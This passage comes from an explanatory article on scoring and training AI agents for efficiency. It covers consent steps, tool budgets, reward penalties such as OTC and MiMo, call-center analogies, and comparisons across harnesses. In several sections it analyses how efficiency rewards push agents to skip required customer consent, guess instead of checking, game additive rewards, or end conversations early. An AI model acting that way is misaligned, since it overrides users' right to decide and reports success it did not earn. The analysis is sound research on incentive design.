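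With too many reminders, however, the agent became confused and sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The model, Gemma 3 12B, is small, and a stronger one might handle repeated checks better. Still, a supporter of efficiency scores could reasonably argue that the first check deserves credit and the fifth does not. But a count of steps doesn't distinguish between them, just as it didn't distinguish useful calls from useless ones in RideWay.

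### Getting permission

In customer service, an extra turn may be required. Under the policies for τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, for example, the agent must list the details of a change and get an explicit yes from the customer before updating the database. A turn penalty can reward an agent for skipping this confirmation.

Suppose an agent needs five turns for a task and uses one of them to ask for consent. An agent that doesn't ask takes four. If the simulated customer wanted the change anyway, the database still ends up in the correct state and the attempt passes the success gate. Skipping the question then raises successes per turn from 0.20 to 0.25.

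RideWay's formula gives no extra credit for finishing below the reference effort, so it is safer if the reference includes the request for consent. But an agent that skips the request can then waste a turn elsewhere without a penalty. If the annotators who set the reference didn't ask for consent, an agent that asks scores 0.78 instead of 1.

Even without an efficiency penalty, a benchmark can fail an agent for doing what the user asked. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, the user wants to confirm a fixed price before the agent sends a job offer. The agent stops before sending it, and the simulated user rates the agent 5 out of 5, but the original checker records a failure because no offer went out. In tasks that change something on a website, stops requested by the user accounted for 138 of the 343 cases in which a rewritten request scored lower than the original.

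An evaluator could score required steps separately. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) proposes a checklist for each task, with more weight on the riskier steps. A language model reads the whole trajectory and answers yes or no to each item. In a trial with 20 research questions, its answers matched human labels at least 94% of the time. On one question, GPT-4.1 got the right answer but did a sum without the required calculator. It scored 84 out of 100 with the weights and 92 without them. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 for following the process but got the answer wrong.

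The trial was small and didn't test consent, and people have to write a checklist for every task. But the approach suits consent well, because the rule is usually clear and the trajectory shows whether the agent followed it. A benchmark could fail any attempt that skips required consent, then score the rest on efficiency.

An agent can ask for permission and still save turns. If it needs approval for three related changes, it can list them in one message and ask once. Asking for approval at every step may not protect people much anyway, since in *Plan-Then-Execute* it didn't improve their judgment of when to trust the agent.

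### Exploring more options

More tool calls can also help when an agent doesn't know where the answer is. Liu and colleagues tested a standard search agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with different limits on how often it could search and how often it could open web pages. They also tested a version that showed the agent how much of its tool-call budget remained.

| Agent | Limit per tool | BrowseComp accuracy | Searches used | Cost per question |
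|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2¢ |
| Standard | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0¢ |
| Standard | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9¢ |
| Shown its remaining budget | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8¢ |

Raising the limit from 10 to 30 led to 75% more searches and almost no gain in accuracy. Raising it to 100 added two points of accuracy but hardly any searches, so that gain may be partly chance. The standard agent leveled off at a limit of 100 because it stopped searching on its own, either because it had settled on an answer or because it was stuck. When the agent had access to its remaining budget, it did as well with a limit of 10 as the standard agent did with 100, using 40% fewer searches.

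Searching beyond the first plausible answer helped more. The agent with the checking step reached 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check, and 24.6% when it used the rest of its budget to make new attempts and then chose among the answers. An efficiency score based on tool calls would count much of that extra work as waste, because an earlier answer had already passed the check.

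The effect of a larger budget also depends on how the agent learned to use it. Shen and colleagues trained web agents with a limit of 10 steps, a limit of 30, or a limit that grew from 10 to 30 during training. On the WebVoyager benchmark, which uses real websites, the agents succeeded on 59.1%, 45.2% and 64.8% of tasks, respectively, compared with 55.8% before training. Agents that started with the long limit learned to wander. On Amazon and GitHub, however, the agent trained with 10 steps succeeded on 74% and 71% of tasks, compared with 48% and 45% for the agent trained with the growing limit, partly because the latter left the site to search the web. These per-site results are uncertain because each site had only about 30 tasks, but exploration plausibly helps less on sites the model already knows well.

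The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* has the broadest evidence that more effort is not always better. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, benchmark and harness, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21. The paper's abstract reports that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties, so accuracy may have fallen in fewer.

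Spending more money didn't reliably improve results either. Only one of the nine benchmarks had its most expensive run among those with the best accuracy for their cost. Two agents that operate websites differed by two percentage points in accuracy, but one cost $171 to test and the other $1,577.

These results aren't direct evidence against extra turns or tool calls, because a model can reason longer without asking a question or looking anything up. On six of the nine benchmarks, runs that used more tokens tended to be more accurate. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use extra reasoning better, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3.

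### Weighing a step against its cost

Whether a step is worth taking depends on how likely it is to prevent an error and how much the error would cost. Let p₀ be the probability of an error without the step, p₁ the probability with it, L the cost of the error and c the cost of the step. The expected cost is p₀ × L without the step and p₁ × L + c with it, so the step is worthwhile if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > c

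Suppose an agent is about to book a restaurant table or transfer $4,000 to a new account. Either way, there is a 6% chance that it has misunderstood the user, and asking for confirmation would reduce this to 1%. Answering takes a few seconds of the user's time, worth 25 cents. The booking is free to cancel, so fixing a mistake costs about $2 of the user's time, but the bank can't reverse the transfer.

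| | Restaurant booking | Bank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | $2 | $4,000 |
| Reduction in the chance of an error | 5 points | 5 points |
| Expected saving from asking | $0.10 | $200 |
| Cost of asking | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Worth asking? | No | Yes |
| Smallest reduction that justifies asking | 12.5 points | 0.006 points |

A tool call can be worth making even when an extra turn on the same task is not. If checking the user's calendar costs 1 cent and removes two points of error from the booking, the check saves 4 cents. The agent should therefore check the calendar, but it should not ask the question.

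In *SWE-Clar*, asking questions cut GPT-5.6 Luna's failure rate from 94% to 51%. If a failed job cost the client $100, the questions would save about $43 per job on average, or nearly $9 per question if the agent asked five. Most clients would probably answer a question to save $9, and a failed $4,000 job would usually cost them far more than $100.

A fixed penalty can't reproduce these decisions because it doesn't include L. In the example, suppose asking takes the agent one turn past the reference effort, and each excess turn multiplies the score by λ. For both the booking and the transfer, the agent's expected score is 0.94 if it doesn't ask and 0.99 × λ if it does. Asking therefore gives the higher score in both cases if λ is above about 0.95, and in neither case if λ is lower. No value of λ rewards the agent for asking before the transfer but not before the booking.

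With RideWay's penalty factor of 0.78 per excess turn, even a question that removed all risk of error would raise the expected score only if the agent had more than a 22% chance of being wrong without it. Accepting that much risk would be reckless for an irreversible transfer. The factor was fitted to judgments about taxi rides, so this is a reason not to reuse it elsewhere rather than a fault in how it was derived.

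Setting a separate reference effort for each kind of task solves part of the problem. If the reference for transfers includes a confirmation and the reference for bookings doesn't, the same λ can work for both. But the right amount of checking can also vary within one kind of task. Sending $20 to a saved contact needs less care than sending $4,000 to a new account, even if both require the same tool calls.

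Success scores have a similar weakness. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks the user's credit card details. They also found agents using the wrong card to book flights. An evaluator who applied the expected-cost rule would need to penalize these failures differently.

How much a step reduces error is harder to measure than the resources it uses. An evaluator can estimate the reduction by running the same tasks with and without the step, as the experiments on clarification and checking did. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses operational problems that a program can solve exactly, so the program can calculate how much each missing fact could change the best decision. Such a calculation is rarely possible for a customer-service conversation.

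An agent that applied the rule on its own would have to estimate its chance of being wrong, and current agents may do this badly. In *HiL-Bench*, some models acted confidently on false beliefs without noticing that information was missing. Others recognized their uncertainty but still made the error.

The benefit of a step can also shrink with repetition. If a second confirmation cut the chance of a mistaken transfer from 1% to 0.9%, it would save another $4 and still be worth its 25-cent cost. But users who see too many confirmations may start approving them without reading, in which case adding another removes no risk.

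The rule should apply only to steps that the agent is free to skip. If a policy requires a customer's consent to a transfer, for example, the agent should ask for it regardless of the calculation, because the customer is entitled to decide even if the agent is certain they would agree.

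## What happens when efficiency becomes a target for training or management?

Suppose a bank's agent makes 20 searches per task. That count is useful information about the agent until the bank trains it to search less. A lower count is then hard to interpret, because the agent may have become better at searching or may have stopped looking things up. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

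Developers usually train agents toward a target with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts each task many times, and each attempt gets a numerical reward. Training then makes the behavior in high-reward attempts more likely. An efficiency penalty lowers the reward of attempts that use more tokens, tool calls or steps.

### A reward for fewer tool calls

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, trained models to answer questions with as few tool calls as possible. Their reward is

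reward = correct × r_tool

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the simpler version, OTC-PPO, r_tool depends only on the number of calls, m:

r_tool = cos(πm / (2m + c))

The constant c sets how harsh the penalty is. It was 4 in the search experiments, so a right answer earned 1 with no tool calls, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.50 with four.

The other version, OTC-GRPO, also uses n, the fewest calls with which the model has answered the same question correctly so far. If n is above zero, the formula simplifies to

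r_tool = sin(πm / (m + n))

This equals 1 when m = n, so the model isn't penalized for making two searches on a question that needs two. If the model has ever answered the question correctly without a tool, n is zero and the first formula applies.

The reward multiplies a score for correctness by a score for making few tool calls, so a wrong answer gets no reward, however few calls the model made. When Wang and colleagues added the two scores instead, the model learned to raise its reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right.

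They also report tool productivity, which is correct answers divided by total tool calls, the same as EgoBench's successes per call. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model. The baseline, Search-R1, learned from a reward for correctness alone. The training data included Natural Questions but not Bamboogle, a set of 64 questions.

| | Search-R1 | OTC-PPO | OTC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
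| Natural Questions: correct | 44.9% | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| Natural Questions: calls per question | 3.28 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| Natural Questions: tool productivity | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Bamboogle: correct | 37.5% | 39.1% | 25.0% |
| Bamboogle: calls per question | 3.64 | 1.83 | 0.78 |
| Bamboogle: tool productivity | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.32 |

On Natural Questions, both versions cut tool calls by more than two thirds with almost no loss of accuracy. Some of the reduction may come from the prompt, because the researchers also told the model to call tools only when necessary. On Bamboogle, OTC-GRPO answered 16 questions correctly, compared with 24 for the baseline, but had three times the baseline's tool productivity, so choosing a model by tool productivity would favor the one with the most wrong answers.

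Accuracy also fell in other tests. With OTC-PPO, a smaller model's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 40.3% to 35.5%. In a preliminary test on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, OTC-GRPO cut code runs from 2.0 to 0.6 per problem, and accuracy dropped from 26.7% to 20.0%. *AdaTIR* (2026) also found that OTC lost accuracy, and proposed adjusting the penalty to the difficulty of the task. On AIME 2024, this method raised accuracy by 6.6 points over a baseline while cutting calls by 44.4%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is about two problems.

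### When guessing earns more than checking

Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time when it answers from memory and 90% of the time when it makes two searches first. The table shows the average reward for each strategy.

| Reward | Guess | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| OTC-PPO with c = 4 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Correctness, minus 0.10 for a right answer that used searches | 0.70 | 0.81 |

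Under OTC-PPO's formula, guessing earns more, although wrong answers earn nothing. The success gate doesn't prevent this because most guesses pass it. If d is the share of the reward that a successful check loses, checking pays only when

d < 1 − (success rate of guessing / success rate of checking)

In this example, d has to be below 22%. If guesses were right 85% of the time, d would have to be below 6%. Training can therefore easily remove a check that only occasionally changes the outcome, even if the mistakes it catches are serious.

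Wang and colleagues argue that, in theory, their reward doesn't reduce accuracy, but they assume the model can reach 100% accuracy, an assumption that rules out the trade-off in the example.

Penalizing each step can shorten an agent's work, but too large a penalty can reduce its accuracy. In *Learning to Route in Visual Space via Multi-Step Embedding Retrieval* (2026), an agent searches a collection of images in several steps. When training rewarded only correctness, the agent's searches grew longer and it ran out of steps more often. Deducting 0.02 from the reward for each step shortened the searches and left accuracy about the same, but deducting 0.05 reduced accuracy.

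Short attempts can also be guesses. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that generates search queries for users, points out that a short output may mean that the user's intent was obvious or that the model guessed a popular query without using the input. Under continued pressure to be brief, the model lost its reasoning too quickly to keep its queries relevant. Rewarding an exact length doesn't solve this, because the model can repeat itself to reach that length.

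However, a model can stop using tools even without a penalty. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) used standard training to teach a model to answer spatial questions about images. The model's tool use fell from around 20% early in training to about 2%, while its accuracy rose. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a model trained only for accuracy often skipped its tools and guessed from the original image. To find out what a penalty does, researchers need to compare the penalized model with one trained the same way but without the penalty.

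### Limiting the penalty

Developers have tried to prevent these failures by penalizing inefficiency only in successful attempts, comparing each attempt only with other successes on the same task, and capping the penalty.

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, used the first of these limits on a small coding agent. A successful attempt earns the full reward if the agent generates no more than N tokens. Beyond that, the reward is

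1 − α × ln(n / N)

where n is the number of tokens and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.1, for example, using twice the allowance would cost 0.07. Failed attempts earn zero regardless of length, so the agent loses nothing extra by exploring a hard problem at length.

The researchers introduced the penalty in the third of five training rounds because the agent's reasoning kept getting longer. They report that it limited this growth "without noticeably degrading performance". The agent's success rate on a standard set of software repairs rose from 53.1% after the second round to 61.5% after the fifth. The agent could therefore still improve under the penalty, but each round also brought new tasks, so the rise doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

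*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's models, combines all three limits. For each task, it takes a reference length L* from the successful attempts. It then deducts from the reward of each successful attempt of length L:

deduction = X × [(L/L* − 1 − δ) / (s − δ)]^γ

The bracketed term stays between 0 and 1, so the deduction never exceeds X. An attempt can exceed the reference by a share δ without any deduction, and the deduction reaches its maximum when the excess is s. The exponent γ controls how quickly the deduction rises between δ and s.

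Suppose X is 0.2, δ is 0.25, s is 1.25 and γ is 1, and the reference is 10,000 tokens. A successful attempt that uses 12,000 tokens loses nothing, one that uses 15,000 loses 0.05, and one that uses 50,000 loses 0.2. The penalty applies only if the model succeeds in more than a set share of its attempts at the task, so it can still explore freely on tasks it usually fails.

A cap of 20% would be low enough to keep checking ahead of guessing in the original example, where the limit was 22%, but not if guesses were right 85% of the time. The minimum success rate wouldn't help in that case, because checking and guessing would both usually succeed.

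*MiMo-V2.6* reports that the penalty improved generalization and slowed the growth in token use, but gives no figures that isolate its effect. Total token use still generally rose during training as the models improved.

Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, identify another problem with combining correctness and efficiency in one reward. If a model gets 1 for a right answer plus 1/(T + 1) for making T tool calls, a right answer with nine calls earns 1.1 and a wrong answer with none earns 1.0, so training will barely distinguish them. Making the efficiency part smaller avoids this, but then it has little influence on how many calls the model makes.

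The method calculates separate training signals for correctness and efficiency. The efficiency signal compares each right answer only with other right answers to the same question, and is zero if there are fewer than two right answers. If the comparison included wrong answers with an efficiency score of zero, they would lower the average and make every right answer look efficient.

They trained a model to answer questions about images, varying the weight given to efficiency. The average below covers five tests, including the two shown.

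| Weight on efficiency | V* Bench | CharXiv | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7% | 51.0% | 75.4% |
| 0.10 | 88.0% | 52.7% | 76.5% |
| 0.15 | 91.1% | 54.1% | 77.7% |
| 0.20 | 87.4% | 51.5% | 75.8% |

Tool use fell from 98% with training for accuracy alone to 2% with this method. The best weight also raised accuracy on all five tests, so fewer calls don't necessarily make answers worse. But a slightly higher weight lost most of the gain, which suggests that developers need to tune the penalty carefully. The experiment didn't test a combined reward, so it doesn't show that separating the signals caused the improvement.

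The result may not apply to customer service, where an agent can't guess a customer's balance. Comparing only right answers doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If half the attempts in the example guess and half check, a weight of 0.15 still favors checking, but the same weight would favor guessing if guesses were right 85% of the time.

### Rewarding better work

Developers can also target waste more directly. *Long-MDR* (2026), a paper on training research agents, penalizes repeated searches even if the final answer is correct, but otherwise lets a successful agent finish early or continue. Such a penalty is less likely to discourage a useful new search. But repeating a search is sometimes justified, and the rule has to allow for that. TAE-Bench's Repeat label can be wrong for the same reason.

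The same reward drops to zero if the agent makes several tool calls in one generation round, although grouping calls can save rounds. Kim and colleagues trained a version of their coding agent on attempts that grouped calls. It averaged 36.6 steps instead of 53.5, and its success rate was 59.6% instead of 61.5%, a drop that an operator might accept in return for fewer steps.

*MiMo-V2.6* has the most encouraging evidence for rewarding quality. For many of its coding tasks, another model inspected all the attempts and ranked the successful ones by qualities such as precision, minimal changes and the absence of side effects. Training then gave more credit to the better solutions. In a comparison without this ranking, the number of turns and tokens grew rapidly, more attempts hit the length limit, and the success rate became hard to improve. With the ranking, the success rate kept rising while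 the number of turns stayed roughly stable. (Turns here are steps in a coding task, not messages to a user.)

For some other coding tasks, the reward multiplies the test result by scores for the quality of the solution and the agent's behavior. The behavior score covers gathering evidence and checking the effects of changes, so an agent that skips those steps can lose credit even if its code passes the tests. This directly counters the incentive to guess if the grading model scores that behavior accurately.

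### Redesigning the tools

An operator can also reduce effort without retraining the agent. In *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools*, Abuzakuk, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026) looked for sequences of actions that agents repeat across tasks and bundled each sequence into a single "meta-tool". For example, agents often looked up a password and then used it to log in to Spotify. A meta-tool does both, which removes the generation round between them.

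To find such sequences, the researchers turn past trajectories into a graph and merge equivalent states, such as those reached by reading the same two documents in different orders. People who know the tools write the merging rules. A program then picks a common transition and extends it as long as more than half of the trajectories continue the same way.

They tested the meta-tools on tasks on simulated websites (VisualWebArena) and in simulated apps (AppWorld).

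| | Websites, GPT-5.1 | Websites, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apps, GPT-5.1 | Apps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in generation rounds | −5.6% | −10.2% | −11.9% | −7.6% |
| Change in cost | −5.7% | −10.2% | −15.0% | −4.2% |
| Success without meta-tools | 20.9% | 25.0% | 69.6% | 89.3% |
| Success with meta-tools | 21.5% | 29.2% | 73.2% | 85.7% |
| Time per task without meta-tools | 226 s | 179 s | 267 s | 76 s |
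| Time per task with meta-tools | 227 s | 163 s | 201 s | 88 s |

The savings are modest but consistent for these two models. The effect on success is less certain. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute Claude's drop on the app tasks to randomness, but GPT-5.1's gain was the same size, six of 168 tasks, so it could be random too. A weaker model, GPT-OSS, used 19% more generation rounds with the meta-tools on a set of website tasks, apparently because it failed to keep track of its earlier steps and kept calling the meta-tools. The researchers also derived the meta-tools from the same benchmarks they used for testing, so the savings on new kinds of tasks could be smaller.

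Rewriting the descriptions of existing tools may save more. *AT-AT* (2026) did this automatically, using past trajectories from three sets of tools. Total tool calls fell by 24%, 29% and 33%. Results improved on one set, but on the other two the quality of the content fell and the agent completed no more tasks than before. These tests were very small, with ten tasks or fewer in at least two of the sets.

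Neither method rewards an agent for guessing, which makes tool redesign safer than a penalty in one respect. But bundling actions can remove a point where the agent should stop to think or ask the user. One of the shopping meta-tools fills in a product review and posts it in a single call, so the agent can't show the user the completed form first. Bundling the steps of a login is safer than bundling a payment with an account closure.

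### Call centers and average handling time

Call centers have long faced a similar problem with human staff. Many track average handling time, which usually covers the conversation, any time on hold and the paperwork afterwards. Shorter calls save wages, and even a small reduction in handling time can greatly reduce waiting. Suppose one person receives 10 calls an hour at random times, and each takes 5 minutes on average to handle. A standard queueing model gives an average wait of 25 minutes. Cutting handling time by 10%, to 4.5 minutes, nearly halves the wait to 13.5 minutes.

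Call center staff can shorten calls without helping anyone. In *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (2005), Brown, Gans and colleagues studied calls to an Israeli bank and noticed a surprising number that lasted less than 10 seconds. In most of these, staff had hung up on customers to get extra rest. The researchers note that this happens elsewhere too, often because incentives put too much emphasis on short calls. The study didn't compare centers with and without a handling-time target, so it can't show how much such targets increase the behavior.

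Transferring a difficult call also keeps it short. In *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (2003), Shumsky and Pinker modelled staff who can either try to solve a problem or refer it to a specialist. They found that a bonus based only on the referral rate isn't always best for the firm, which may also need to reward the number of customers served. Rewarding volume can therefore be useful when balanced with other incentives.

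Managers often pair call length with first-contact resolution, the share of problems that staff solve without a further call. Suppose one employee averages 4 minutes per call and resolves 60% of problems, while another averages 6 minutes and resolves 95%. If customers keep calling until their problem is solved, with the same chance of success each time, the first employee's approach takes 6.7 minutes per solved problem and the second's takes 6.3, so the shorter calls use more staff time overall. First-contact resolution can also mislead, because a customer who gives up and never calls back can be counted as a solved problem.

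The analogy with AI agents holds where a score counts effort but misses part of the result. An agent can improve its score by ending a conversation early, handing it to a person, or leaving the customer to come back later. First-contact resolution works much like a success gate, and both fail if the criteria for a solved problem are wrong.

The analogy fails in other ways. An employee on a long call keeps other callers waiting, while an operator can run many copies of an agent at once, so shortening each conversation does less to reduce queues. Agents also don't need rest, so they have no reason to hang up unless their training rewards it. If it does, an agent can learn to hang up quickly, and every copy will do the same. Each step of MiMo-V2.6's training used about 25,000 attempts, roughly the number of 4-minute calls an employee could take in a year of full-time work. Unlike call center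 managers, developers can test a new reward on simulated customers before any real customer has to deal with the result.

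## How can agents be compared fairly on efficiency?

Two agents can swap places in an efficiency ranking even though neither has changed. The order depends on which attempts the evaluator averages, what budget the agents get, and what counts as effort. It also depends on the harness and, in conversations, on the simulated user.

### Which attempts to include

Suppose a benchmark has 10 easy tasks and 10 hard ones. Agent A solves only the easy tasks, with 5 tool calls each. Agent B solves the easy tasks with 5 calls each and the hard ones with 25. B averages 15 calls per solved task and A averages 5, so B looks three times as wasteful, although it uses the same number of calls as A on every task both solve.

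*M-Plan* (2026), a paper on planning agents, describes this problem as common in its benchmarks and divides the average by the success rate to correct for it. In this example, that raises A's figure to 10 and leaves B's at 15, so A still looks better. The table compares this correction with some others. The path ratio assumes reference efforts of 5 calls for easy tasks and 25 for hard ones.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
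|---|---|---|
| Calls per success, successes only | 5 | 15 |
| The same, divided by the success rate | 10 | 15 |
| Calls per task, jointly solved tasks only | 5 | 5 |
| All calls divided by successes, if A makes 25 calls before each failure | 30 | 15 |
| All calls divided by successes, if A makes 3 calls before each failure | 8 | 15 |
| Path ratio over all tasks (higher is better) | 0.50 | 1.00 |

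Liu and colleagues compared pairs of models in TAE-Bench on the tasks that both had solved. This method shows whether one agent needs more calls than another for the same work, but it leaves out tasks that only one of the agents can solve, and the shared set shrinks as the evaluator adds models. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) gave four older models 198 graduate-level science questions and a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. There were only 71 questions on which all four models finished their answers.

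Comparing models only on the problems they all finished can also change which one ranks first. On 500 mathematics problems with the same token limit, GPT-OSS 20B scored highest overall. Qwen-3 32B scored highest on the problems that all four models finished, because this subset excluded the problems on which it had run out of tokens.

An operator pays for failures too, so it may care most about total cost divided by successes, which *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) calls cost per successful execution. This figure depends heavily on how soon an agent gives up. In the example, A looks better than B if it makes fewer than 10 calls before each failure. Giving up early on an impossible task is sensible, but the measure doesn't count the ten customers who still need help. It equals the cost of getting a correct answer by retrying only if every attempt at every task has the same chance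 of success, and A would never solve the hard tasks however often the operator reran it.

The path ratio credits B for the hard tasks without penalizing it for their length, but it requires a good reference for every task.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, checked whether this selection effect matters in practice. The researchers, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared successive models on the share of tasks each could solve at least twice, how reliably it solved those tasks, and how many output tokens it needed. Newer models used significantly fewer tokens on four of six benchmarks. Because they also solved harder tasks, this comparison could have understated their gains, so the researchers repeated it on tasks that every model could solve. The effects on those four benchmarks were similar, so selection didn't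 explain the result.

Evaluators should measure success and efficiency over the same attempts, whichever attempts they include. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, calculates success, time and tokens over one set of attempts, including timeouts and tool errors, and labels any figures that cover only successful attempts.

### Fixing the budget or the score

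An agent often succeeds more when it can spend more, so one success rate is only a point on a curve. An evaluator can fix the expenditure and compare success rates, or fix a success rate and compare how much each agent must spend to reach it. Suppose two agents, C and D, have these success rates, and each spends its whole budget:

| Budget per task | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 15% |
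| $2 | 44% | 40% |
| $5 | 46% | 50% |
| $10 | 46% | 60% |

C is better at $1 and $2, and D is better at $5 and $10. C reaches a 40% success rate for half of what D costs. Only D reaches 50%, at $5, so C's cost for that target is undefined.

Real models can also change rank when the token limit changes. Guedes de Souza and Panisson tested four models on grade-school mathematics problems. With a limit of 256 tokens per answer, LLaMA-3.3 70B scored 62.4% and GPT-OSS 20B scored 48.6%. With 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS scored 94.9%, the highest of the four. These models answered single questions without tools, but a limit on an agent's steps or spending can have the same effect.

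A fixed budget works well when it is large enough that raising it further would barely improve scores. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the limit on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, from about 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points on average. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so scores at a small fixed budget can understate progress. Reporting the score at which each agent levels off avoids this, but some agents don't level off within any budget the evaluator can afford.

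A fixed target score is useful for tracking how far the resources needed to reach a known level of performance have fallen. It is misleading when the target is too easy, because agents get no credit for exceeding it. For example, a 40% target would not show that D can reach 60%.

An evaluator can measure the curve's success rate at $1 either by running the agent with a $10 limit and recording how often it had succeeded by the time it had spent $1, or by running it separately with a $1 limit. The two methods can give different curves because an agent that knows it has only $1 may work differently.

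### The Pareto frontier

An evaluator can also plot success against cost to find agents that are clearly worse choices. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The Pareto frontier is the set of agents that no other agent dominates.

The table shows some current coding agents from Artificial Analysis' *Codex vs. OpenCode* and *Claude Code vs. OpenCode*. The index averages scores on three benchmarks, which cover changing code, working in a terminal and answering questions about code. The GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex harness and the Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code. The last two columns compare each agent with all 26 agents on the two lists.

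| Model and reasoning setting | Index | Cost per task | Minutes per task | On cost frontier | On time frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol, extra high | 50 | $0.90 | 12.6 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, medium | 49 | $1.20 | 11.6 | No | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum | 52 | $1.51 | 21.9 | Yes | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2, medium | 53 | $2.89 | 15.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 58 | $7.51 | 31.3 | Yes | Yes |
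| Claude Fable 5.2, extra high | 58 | $15.47 | 53.3 | No | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 56 | $44.22 | about 130 | No | No |

Raising Claude Fable 5.2 from the high setting to extra high doubled the cost without improving its index score. The maximum setting cost almost six times as much as high and scored two points lower, though a gap that small may be noise. Because high cost less and scored at least as well, neither of the other settings is on the frontier, whatever a point is worth in dollars.

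Which agents are on the frontier depends on whether efficiency is measured by cost or time. GPT-6.1 Sol is on the cost frontier but not the time frontier, and the reverse is true of GPT-6.2 Astra at medium effort. If an evaluator considers cost and time together, both agents stay on the frontier, so adding measures makes it harder to rule out agents.

Being on the frontier is also weak evidence that an agent is worth using. GPT-6 Luna is on the cost frontier because it is the cheapest agent on either list, at $0.19 per task, but its index is only 26.

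*AI Agents That Matter* (2024), an early call for cost-controlled evaluation, points out that an operator can also mix agents by choosing between them at random for each task. Sending five sixths of tasks to GPT-6.1 Sol and one sixth to Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort would give an expected index of 53 for $2.51 per task. Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort has the same index and costs $2.89 per task, but it is much faster than the mixture, which would average about 23 minutes.

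### Changing only the harness

Each row in that table describes a model in a particular harness, so it doesn't show how much of the cost is due to the model. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a shell. They also reran many of the combinations unchanged. The table below shows the average cost per attempt on 45 difficult software repairs. Where there are two figures, the second is from the rerun.

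| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | Highest cost ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash (yuan) | 0.56, 0.52 | 0.97, 1.06 | 1.81, 2.09 | 3.2, 4.0 |
| HY4-Preview (yuan) | 2.41, 1.63 | 4.13, 3.20 | 2.86, 2.42 | 1.7, 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (yuan) | 0.66 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (yuan) | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (dollars) | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 1.08 |

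For GLM-5.3-Flash, the harness alone changed the cost by a factor of three to four. The higher cost came with no detectable improvement in the pass rate, as 41 of 90 attempts passed in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode. For Claude Opus 5.5, the harness hardly affected the cost.

Liu and Han attribute the difference to the length of the instructions and tool definitions sent with each request, how much of the earlier conversation the harness retains, and how many steps the model needs. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions each time, while mini-SWE-agent sends only 800. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, so mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens in total even though it sent the least at each step.

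Putting every model in the same harness doesn't make the comparison entirely fair, because the choice of harness could determine which model looks cheaper. Moving from Claude Code to OpenCode cut GLM-5.3-Flash's cost by about 70% and raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's by about a third. An evaluator should name the harness and, if possible, test each model in more than one.

Costs also vary by chance. HY4-Preview cost about a third less when rerun in OpenCode, so a 30% difference between single runs on this many tasks may be due to chance. Success rates are noisy too. At the median, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Swapping the model changed 26%.

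Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report a much larger effect. With the same model, the OpenCode harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the Goose harness, with similar success rates. But their figures for one model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, imply that Goose used only about 750 tokens per step. That is fewer than mini-SWE-agent's instructions and tool definitions alone, even though Vats and Golev describe Goose as a heavyweight harness that loads a list of the project's files in advance. Goose's total probably leaves out most of the text it resends. Vats and Golev acknowledge that differences in token accounting may contribute to the gap, so the range Liu and Han found, from under 10% to about fourfold, is more credible.

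### Calls, tokens, dollars and seconds

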